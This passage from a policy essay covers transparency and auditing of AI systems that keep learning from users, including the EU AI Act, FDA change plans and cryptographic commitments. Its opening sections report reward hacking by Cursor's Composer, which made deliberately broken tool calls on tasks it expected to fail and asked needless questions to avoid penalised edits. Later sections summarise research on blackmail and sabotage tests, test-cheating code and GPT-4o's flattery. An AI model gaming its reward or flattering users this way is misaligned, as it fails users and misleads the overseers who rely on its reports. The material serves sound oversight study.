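Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from what programmers do with its work, a signal that is harder to influence with flattery. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the result before release. In live comparisons, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less for responses.

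Composer also found two loopholes in its reward. A simpler reward helps to explain the first. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified rule for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

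0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by staying silent when the chance is below 25%, which is what Cursor wants.

Cursor accidentally created a similar zero when training Composer, a model that uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor threw out any training example with an invalid tool call, so these examples brought neither reward nor penalty. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken tool call. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

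The second loophole was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward encouraged more questions than that. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less code. Meta's reactions, by contrast, had pushed its models toward fewer questions.

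Composer could find both loopholes by trial, without reading the rule, so hiding the rule from the model wouldn't have prevented these faults.

Publishing the rule might have helped people find the first fault, the treatment of broken calls, sooner. Cursor could fix that fault, and knowing about it would have been of little use to an attacker. Cursor published both faults after fixing them, but for the second it mentions only a "quirk" in the reward function, so other developers can't check whether their own rewards have the same one.

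Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model avoids it. They describe each attempt at reward hacking as a kind of bug report. The argument is persuasive for code, where users can see that the work isn't finished, but less so for personal advice, because ChatGPT's users had themselves been rewarding the fault.

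### Should the rule be hidden from the model?

A description of the learning rule might help a model that can reason about its training, though not one that learns only by trial and error. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in one model and urges developers who find it during training to disclose it. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case involving Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned more about how they might be graded as training went on, and that their guesses were sometimes wrong. If the rule is hidden from such a model, it has to guess, as the loan applicants in an earlier section did.

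A developer can tell a model what it should do and why without telling it how training will score it. Good evidence suggests that explaining the aims helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations that tempted it to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail or sabotage. It gave in 22% of the time. That rate fell to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons.

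A different set of examples did at least as well with about a tenth as much text. In these, the user faced the dilemma, and the model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This training also improved Claude's behavior in a broader automated audit, whereas training on situations like those in the test mainly improved the test results. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) likewise found that behavior in much smaller models transfers better to new situations when training includes the reason for it.

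A developer can explain its aims to a model with little risk of harmful gaming, because a model that acts on those aims is doing what the developer wants. But the explanation may not be enough if the reward favors something else. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the April update made GPT-4o more flattering.

The evidence on telling a model how training scores it is more mixed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on code that cheated by returning the answer a test expected. It instructed the models during training to care only about passing the tests, then removed the instruction. With two of the four wordings, a model wrote better code than before training, even though every training example had cheated. The model had apparently linked cheating to the instruction rather than learning it as a general habit.

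In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models given a similar instruction exploited a loophole almost every time during training, but almost never after the instruction was removed. Describing a flaw in the scoring can make a model exploit it more during training but less afterward. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used this technique to train some Claude models, but it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes labeling training examples with how they were evaluated, so that the model can learn which scores came from weak checks. Only two small experiments support this approach so far.

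These methods are harder to use in a system that keeps learning from its users. A developer has to know about a flaw before describing it, and Cursor evidently hadn't foreseen the broken tool calls. The developer also has to remove the instruction before people use the model, but Composer trains on real sessions with programmers, who wouldn't want it instructed to exploit a loophole while it edits their code.

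The strongest case for hiding something from a model is for hiding the questions used to test it. A model that has seen them may pass without having the quality the test is meant to measure. Publishing the questions also exposes them to later models, because developers train new models on text from the internet. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished training on internet text before Anthropic published its blackmail test, so the models couldn't have learned about the test at that stage. A developer can remove pages about a test from its own training data, but it can't make other developers do the same.

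A developer could still publish a list of what its tests cover without revealing the questions. In April 2025, such a list would have shown that OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

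## What do regulators and auditors need to see?

An operator can show regulators and auditors more than it shows the public, because they can promise to keep it confidential. But a system that keeps learning may change before they finish checking it, so they need evidence about how the system changes as well as access to the current version.

### Why an audit goes out of date

If an auditor spends six weeks testing a system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's coding model has done, the operator could update it about 200 times before the testing ends. Memory causes a similar problem. An assistant with ten million users has ten million separate memory stores, and most of them will change while the auditor is reading a few.

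The auditor can instead examine the process that produces each version. To do this, the auditor needs the learning rule, the tests run before each update and a change log. The findings stay useful as long as the operator keeps the same rule, applies it as described and keeps running the same tests.

The log should list changes to the rule itself separately from routine updates. OpenAI changed the rule in April 2025, when it began using thumbs-up votes as a reward. If a log had recorded that change, an auditor would have known that the previous review no longer applied.

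An unchanged rule can produce a worse system when users start behaving differently, so examining the process isn't enough. The auditor could also write its own test questions and have the operator run them automatically on every update. The operator sees the questions once they reach its servers, so the auditor would have to replace them regularly.

### Four questions for an overseer

The table lists what an overseer would need to know about a learning system, and how it could check the operator's answers.

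| Question | Records needed | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system learn from? | Every feedback signal and how the operator scores it | Trace some training examples back to the events behind them |
| Who can influence it, and how much? | Caps, filters and the share of data from the largest contributors | Vote from test accounts and see how many votes count |
| What blocks a bad update? | Tests, pass marks, all results and who can overrule a failure | Submit a deliberately damaged update |
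| How does the operator reverse one? | Saved versions and a record of what went into each | Order a practice rollback |

Answering the second question requires measurements as well as the rule. Even with a cap of five votes per account, one company's staff would have a great deal of influence over the answers to accounting questions if they cast a third of all the votes on them. For the third question, a perfect record of passed tests is ambiguous, because the updates may all have been good or the tests may be too easy. Running a deliberately damaged update through the tests would help show which.

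Reversing an update to the weights can be fairly simple, as when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours. Memory is harder to repair. If an assistant stores a false preference in March and a background process works it into a longer summary in April, deleting the March note leaves the summary in place. So the operator needs to record where each memory came from and which later memories drew on it.

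### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but they apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the July 2026 changes. Providers of these high-risk systems must reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. A lender's system runs this risk if it learns only from approved loans, because it has no data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

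Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoning. Their technical documentation must describe what the system optimizes for, how they obtained and selected its data, and what relevant changes they have made during its life. Responsible staff must date and sign the test reports. If an authority gives its reasons, it can demand the documentation and any automatic logs the provider controls, and it must treat this material as confidential.

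The Act also addresses audits that go out of date when a system changes. A provider normally has to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but a planned change doesn't count as substantial if the first assessment covered it and the documentation describes it. A credit-scoring system could therefore retrain every month without a new assessment each time. The provider must describe planned changes in detail and explain how the system will keep complying, so a plan to "retrain whenever useful" would probably fail. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on the size of a planned change.

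For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, providers assess their own systems. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and certain regulated products. They can get full access to training and test data when they need it, but can examine a model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

These provisions cover the first and third questions better than the other two. They require protection against poisoning but no measure of how much one person can influence the system. A provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the provisions don't expressly require the provider to keep an earlier version. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*, calls monitoring after release "key" for systems that continue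 to learn.

None of these duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead submit a plan of future changes along with the device, and if FDA authorizes both, it can make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes the three parts of a plan:

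- a description of each change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will get it
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

One of the FDA's examples is a device that highlights possible cancers on live images. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to be faster, as long as it still finds enough of the cancers and doesn't wrongly flag too much healthy tissue. If a retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the device with a different dose of its imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that.

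Pass marks also prevent a manufacturer from improving one result at the expense of another. Healthcare Dive describes an FDA example in which a manufacturer wants to retrain an intensive-care alarm to raise fewer false alarms without becoming less sensitive. The plan wouldn't allow a version that, say, reduced false alarms from 40 to 25 a day but caught 90% of emergencies instead of 95%.

The FDA reviews the whole plan and recommends that a public summary give the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements. Users should also be told about each change after it happens. Publishing these details probably carries little risk for an imaging device, because a stranger can't easily feed it thousands of false scans. The risk is greater for an assistant that learns from public votes, because strangers can submit false votes more easily.

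The procedure has limits. Plans are optional, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) states that the guidance isn't binding. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. FDA doesn't review each update made under a plan. The manufacturer tests the update and documents it in its own quality records, so the safeguard depends partly on the manufacturer's honesty.

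FDA also wants plans to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. That suits a device that looks for cancers, since doctors can eventually find out which findings were right. A medical chatbot gives many kinds of advice, so no single pass mark would cover them all. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices based on generative AI. Other countries may adopt similar plans. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalized a document on how to do so.

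### Platforms, filings and voluntary audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain how their recommendation algorithms work and how they test them. These services must also pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers approved by a national authority can request internal data to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must then propose an alternative.

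The Commission has used its powers to track changes to an algorithm. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. Investigators could use those documents to reconstruct a change log, though the order didn't require X to write one.

Since March 2022, China has required providers of recommendation algorithms to file with the regulator if their services could influence public opinion. They must file within ten working days of launch and report changes to the filed information within the same period. The regulator receives a self-assessment, while the public sees a much shorter description. China later extended the requirement to generative AI. A system that updates every five hours could go through 67 versions in ten working days, although most updates wouldn't change anything in the filing.

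In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after the auditors start. Those standards could require a change log and records of failed tests, which would make the audits much more useful for systems that keep learning.

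### Showing a rule without publishing it

Cofone and Strandburg argue that lawmakers should decide separately what an operator must disclose, to whom, when and on what legal terms. They prefer disclosure to the public. When that would invite serious gaming or copying, they would accept disclosure to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, to expert agencies, or to courts that seal the evidence. Unions and public interest groups could sometimes play a similar part.

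An operator can disclose part of a system by explaining its general method, publishing statistics about its data, or releasing code with the sensitive lines removed. Each of these may leave out what an auditor most needs. A hiring company can truthfully say that its method considers fairness without revealing that its training data favor one group. Released code can leave out the weights, as X's did earlier in 2026.

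Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that operators disclose how they monitor and update their models. They believe operators can do this without encouraging gaming. That seems right for a lender that retrains once a year on repaid loans. But when strangers supply the training data, a full description of the update process includes the vote cap and the filters for new accounts, which an attacker would want to know. The operator of the two-reply assistant might divide the information as follows.

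| | Public | Approved researchers | Auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of feedback | Full list | Full list | Full list, with examples |
| Vote cap and account-age cutoff | Their existence | Their measured effects | Exact values |
| Release tests | Topics and results | Retired questions | Current questions |
| Votes | Totals | Anonymized sample | Complete log |
| Change log | Dates and summaries | Summaries and test results | Complete log |

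Disclosure can also happen in phases. The operator first discloses basic information, and an overseer demands more if that information suggests a problem. For example, if the assistant's error rate in Portuguese rises from 8% to 20% after an update, the auditor could ask for the Portuguese votes and filters. Cofone and Strandburg think an operator that can't produce error rates at all has failed a minimum standard, and regulators might ban its system until the operator can produce them.

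If an auditor receives documents in phases, a system that learns every few hours may change again before the second set arrives. The operator therefore has to keep the votes and versions from each update, even if nobody has asked for them yet.

### Committing to a rule in advance

An auditor who receives a secret rule in June can't tell from the document whether the operator wrote it in March or the night before. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a cryptographic solution that would let people verify that an organization applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule is secret. They argue that publishing the source code isn't enough because it doesn't prove that the organization ran that code.

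Their solution uses a commitment, which fixes a document without revealing it. A common way to make one is with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The operator of the two-reply assistant could use it like this:

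1. On March 1, the operator writes its rule in a file, including a cap of five votes and a minimum account age of 30 days.
2. It adds a long random number, r, and publishes the fingerprint C = SHA-256(r, rule).
3. In June, the operator gives the auditor the file and r in confidence.
4. The auditor calculates the fingerprint and compares it with C.

If the two fingerprints match, the auditor has the file from March. They would differ if the operator had since raised the cap from five to fifty.

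The random number r prevents outsiders from guessing the rule. With ten possible caps and 30 possible ages, the file has only 300 likely versions. If C didn't depend on r, someone who knew the rest of the wording could instantly calculate all 300 fingerprints and see which one matched. If r has 256 bits, the attacker would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ numbers. This makes r a good key by the tests used earlier, although it protects only the commitment, not the cap itself.

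A dishonest operator might publish fingerprints for several rules in March, then in June reveal whichever rule looks best. To prevent this, regulators could require the operator to publish all its fingerprints in a single numbered list and link each model version to one entry. The auditor can ask to see every file on the list. If each new entry also includes the previous fingerprint, the operator can't quietly remove or replace an old one.

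The same method can protect the auditor from suspicion. If the auditor publishes the fingerprint of its hidden test questions before an update, the operator can later check that the auditor didn't choose the questions after the update to make it look bad.

### Proving that the rule was run

A matching fingerprint shows that the operator didn't alter the file, but not that the operator used it. The operator could have committed to a cap of five and run software with no cap.

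An auditor with access to the votes can check this by applying the rule to the log and comparing the result with the assistant's behavior. It can also cast six votes from each of several test accounts and see whether the operator counts only five. An auditor without access to the votes could rely on a zero-knowledge proof, which Kroll and colleagues also recommend. Such a proof shows that a committed rule, applied to committed data, produced a particular result, without revealing either the rule or the data.

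Capping and counting votes takes little computation, so a proof for that part of the rule should be practical. Training a neural network takes far more. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples for a network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that took less than a second to prove each step for a simpler network of the same size.

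If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a single step for a model with 27 billion would take about four weeks by the first method and up to 45 minutes by the second. At that rate, the second method could prove six steps in a five-hour cycle. These are rough estimates, and better methods or more machines would reduce the time. But on the published figures, proving every update to a large assistant would still take too long.

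*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation. The operator saves the model at regular points during training, and the auditor repeats some of the stretches in between. Suppose an operator divides a training run into 1,000 stretches and cheats in ten of them. An auditor who repeats 100 at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one. If the operator cheats in only one stretch, the chance is 10%. Because of small rounding differences, repeated training rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the auditor has to tolerate slight mismatches. Other researchers have found ways to forge the saved records.

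Even a perfect proof of training leaves two gaps. The operator might have left votes out of the log or invented some, and so trained the model correctly on false data. Receipts would let voters check that the committed log includes their votes. The operator might also train one model and release another. An auditor can look for this by asking the public product and the certified copy the same questions and comparing the answers.

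A proof also can't show whether the rule is good. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a proof would have confirmed that OpenAI trained the model as intended, even though the update made it sycophantic.

### Leaks, captured auditors and missed flaws

Every additional overseer could leak the rule. If 27 national authorities each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 24%. Operators can reduce this risk by letting overseers inspect the rule without taking a copy. Notified bodies under the AI Act can visit a provider's premises and use remote access to its data. The harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. An operator can change a vote cap the same day, but it can't quickly replace a scoring formula that took years to develop.

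Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can choose which one to use. Cofone and Strandburg warn that intermediaries have interests of their own, and that their funding needs attention. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Regulators could assign AI auditors in the same way, if there were enough of them.

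Qualified people are scarce because, as Cofone and Strandburg note, the work can require knowledge of both data science and the subject in question. An audit of an AI medical assistant, for example, needs someone who understands its training and someone who can recognize bad medical advice. Reviewing every update by hand would be impractical, since at four hours each, 1,750 updates a year would occupy four full-time experts for a single product. Automated tests could cover the routine updates, leaving experts to examine failed tests and changes to the rule. This works only if the operator labels its changes honestly, so auditors would also need to review a random sample of the updates labeled routine.

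The hardest objection to answer is that auditors will miss flaws that outsiders would have found. A few auditors who review a secret learning rule may share blind spots, as the specialists behind the cash-machine processors did, and nobody else can correct them.

Operators could bring in more reviewers by publishing each rule some time after they stop using it. If they had committed to the rule in advance, anyone could confirm that the published version was genuine. Outsiders might find a flaw in the old rule that also affects the current one, and they could judge whether the auditors should have caught it. But if the rule has hardly changed, publishing the old version gives attackers most of the current one.

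## What do users need to know?

Anything an operator tells its users also reaches attackers, so the operator should disclose facts that help users and are of little use to attackers. A fact helps users if it could change a choice they make. For example, someone who has just told an assistant about a diagnosis might not rate its answer if they knew that a rating sends the company the whole conversation. But hardly anyone would choose differently if they knew that the company ignores ratings from accounts less than 30 days old.

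| Choice | Worth knowing | Of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to share something | Whether the operator trains on it or stores it, and whether deletion undoes that | How the operator mixes its training data |
| Whether to rate an answer | Whether votes train the model, what goes with a vote, and whether the user can take it back | The cutoff for suspicious votes |
| Whether to trust a recommendation | The main signals, and what the system has assumed about the user | Exact weights and spam filters |
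| Whether to contest an outcome | The data behind it, what would have changed it, and who can review it | The full formula |

The exact thresholds, which attackers most want to know, don't help users make any of these choices. Users whose votes never count are a partial exception, because knowing this would save them the time they spend voting. The operator can warn people that it ignores some votes without saying which.

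### Sharing something with an assistant

A company can train a model on a conversation, and its assistant can also store a memory of that conversation. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes these as separate settings, so a person who turns memory off may still be supplying training data. The table shows what the companies behind the three best-known assistants told users on personal plans in the second half of 2026.

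| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats | By default | If the user allows it | If a setting called "Keep activity" is on |
| Shows the user | A summary of its memory | A list of topics it remembers | A summary of its memory |
| If the user deletes a chat | Saved memories remain | Memories remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers |

Each opt-out has exceptions. OpenAI may still train on sessions in a special program for cybersecurity work, and it has a separate setting for the files and other context that its coding tool accesses. Anthropic can use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says users' settings don't control how Google turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services. If human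 reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

Opting out also comes too late for some data. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that opting out keeps stored chats out of future training runs, but does not remove them from runs that have already started or models that already exist. If someone shares a draft novel in March and opts out in June, a run that began in April can still include the draft. Users therefore need to know about training before they share something.

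Memories are easier to remove, but the steps differ between assistants. Gemini users can delete a chat to make the assistant forget it, but they can't expect the same from Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises people to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any other copy in the memory summary, files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but doesn't delete the source.

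ChatGPT users also can't see everything that shapes the answers they get. OpenAI says the memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. For example, ChatGPT might infer from several chats about rent and debt that a user is short of money and start suggesting cheaper hotels, and the user might never find that inference written down. Google lists "personalised insights" among the things Gemini generates and lets users correct its memory summary, but its notice doesn't promise that the summary contains every insight. By contrast, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users that everything Claude remembers is in the list of topics.

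Users deciding what to share need to know which subjects an AI system's inferences about them can cover, but not how the system makes those inferences. Claude doesn't store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a setting for them, whereas Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when its memory is on. Companies can publish these limits safely, since knowing that Claude avoids storing diagnoses doesn't help anyone plant a false preference for a brand.

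At work, someone other than the user may control Claude's memory. If an organization's owner turns memory off, Claude stops using the stored entries, but Anthropic keeps them. Employees can't view or delete them until the owner turns memory back on.

### Rating an answer

Giving an answer a thumbs-up can let a company train on the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may do this even if the user has opted out of training. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Anthropic doesn't state in its notice whether opting out of training changes this.

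When a person with "Keep activity" off submits feedback on a conversation, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Someone who complains about a recipe in the evening could therefore also send Google a conversation about a medical test from that morning. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years.

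None of these notices describes a way to remove a vote's influence from a model that has already learned from it. Whether that influence can be removed matters more to users than how much weight the vote had. It would also help users to know that their votes may affect the answers other people get, because they might then consider whether an answer was accurate as well as whether they enjoyed it. Telling users this wouldn't help attackers, since companies already publish that they train on votes.

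People try to work out what the buttons mean. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber worried that the presence of the thumbs buttons meant OpenAI was training on the chats. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible when training is off, and that the help page wasn't clear about how OpenAI used such feedback. The subscriber was wrong about what the buttons' presence meant, but pressing them can send a conversation for training. We can't tell from one thread how common this mistake is, but a sentence of explanation beside the buttons would prevent it.

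### Trusting a recommendation

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must set out in plain language the main parameters, including the most significant criteria for suggesting something, and any options users have to change them. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. The law firm notes that platforms must explain the parameters' relative importance but needn't list every one, and that this duty doesn't apply to search engines.

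An older rule, the European Union's platform-to-business regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, 2019), protects businesses that depend on a platform, such as a hotel on a booking site. It requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters of their rankings. Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* reports that they must also describe the parameters' relative importance, but don't have to disclose algorithms. They also don't have to reveal information that would, "with reasonable certainty", enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

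That exemption is narrower than Google's claim in court that a spam-fighting signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. A search engine can't refuse to mention page-loading speed, one of the EU's sample parameters, merely because some websites will respond by making their pages faster, which helps consumers. But the list of network providers that an operator associates with fake accounts would probably qualify, because attackers would switch to a different provider.

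The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, although the Digital Markets Act relies on its definitions (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended keeping the regulation (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation*). The member states agreed on their own position on the package in October (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and must now negotiate with Parliament.

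A list of parameters also leaves out much of what matters in a system that learns. A platform could truthfully list "your activity" for ten years while changing which activities count and how it interprets them. Suppose someone on X copies the link to a misleading post to warn a friend. X's ranking gives a predicted link copy 40 times the weight of a predicted like, so X may treat the copy as a sign of strong interest. The user needs to know that copying a link counts as approval, and for much more than a like. The exact figure matters little to the user, although an auditor would want it.

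Both EU rules suit platforms that rank other people's posts or offers. It is less clear how they apply to an assistant that recommends a product in a private chat. Users of such an assistant have another reason to ask what its advice is based on, because a website may have planted a false memory in it. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under an answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. If a laptop recommendation rests on a brand preference the user never expressed, the list may reveal it. However, OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, so a memory that isn't listed could still have influenced the answer.

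### Contesting an outcome

People have a stronger right to an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her credit standing too low. The agency told her that it gave certain facts about her equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. The Austrian court that heard the case thought the information she had received implied that her credit was good.

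In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

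The company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, states that national law can't make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is tiered disclosure in which a judge or regulator, rather than the company, decides what each tier contains.

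The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy when a system keeps learning. If a lender retrains its model every month and a customer asks in June about a refusal in March, an explanation based on June's model could be wrong. The lender would have to keep the March version, or at least enough records to explain it. It should also date the explanation, because a customer might be told that three years at the same address would have been enough, wait until she qualifies, and find that the retrained system now requires four.

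Such explanations do reveal part of the rule. Suppose a system adds up ten weighted factors and compares the total with a threshold. Each exact explanation of what would have reversed a refusal identifies one point where the decision flips, and ten sufficiently different points determine the rule. Rejected applicants could pool their letters and reconstruct it. Rounding the figures or regularly retraining the system would slow them down. The reconstruction does little harm if the factors are hard to fake, such as three years of rent payments.

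The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, so it usually wouldn't help someone who got a bad restaurant suggestion. If an assistant has stored a false fact, a more practical remedy is for the user to correct the memory directly, provided the assistant shows it.

### Does telling users help?

The best evidence that explanations help comes from people who were already in a dispute. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that Uber drivers defended their rights as workers by using their right to obtain their personal data. The article covers a study by the European Trade Union Institute, whose researchers think the EU's simplification package would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Austrian customer also had a specific refusal to challenge, and she needed a regulator and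 several courts to make any progress.

The ranking rule for businesses had little visible effect for years. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* calls the regulation dormant for most of its existence, until regulators became more active. In November 2025 the Italian regulator ordered Refurbed, a marketplace, to change its terms, and Booking changed its own in January 2026 as a French regulator's deadline expired. These cases show that regulators can get companies to rewrite their terms, but not that any hotel or shop understood its ranking better afterward.

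Article 27 puts the explanation in the terms and conditions, which ordinary users have less reason to study than a hotel does. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the impact of the Act's transparency rules depends critically on the bodies that oversee platforms. That is plausible for risks that no individual can see, such as a feed that gradually promotes worse health advice to everyone. But an overseer can't decide for a user whether to mention a diagnosis or press a button.

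People form theories even when they are told nothing, as ChatGPT's users did about its flattery. A wrong theory can harm the people who hold it, as it did the simulated loan applicants. A clear notice could correct such theories, but only if people see it when they are making the choice. The better update notices that OpenAI has promised would help in the same way, by telling users when an assistant they had learned to judge has changed.

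An operator could test its notices by showing half its users a line beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons saying that a vote may send the whole conversation for training, and later asking both groups what happens when they vote. If 60% of those who saw the line answered correctly, compared with 20% of the others, the notice would have informed people even if they voted as often as before, since many may not mind sharing their conversations. A drop in votes on conversations about health or money would be stronger evidence, because it would mean that some users had been sharing things they would rather have kept private.
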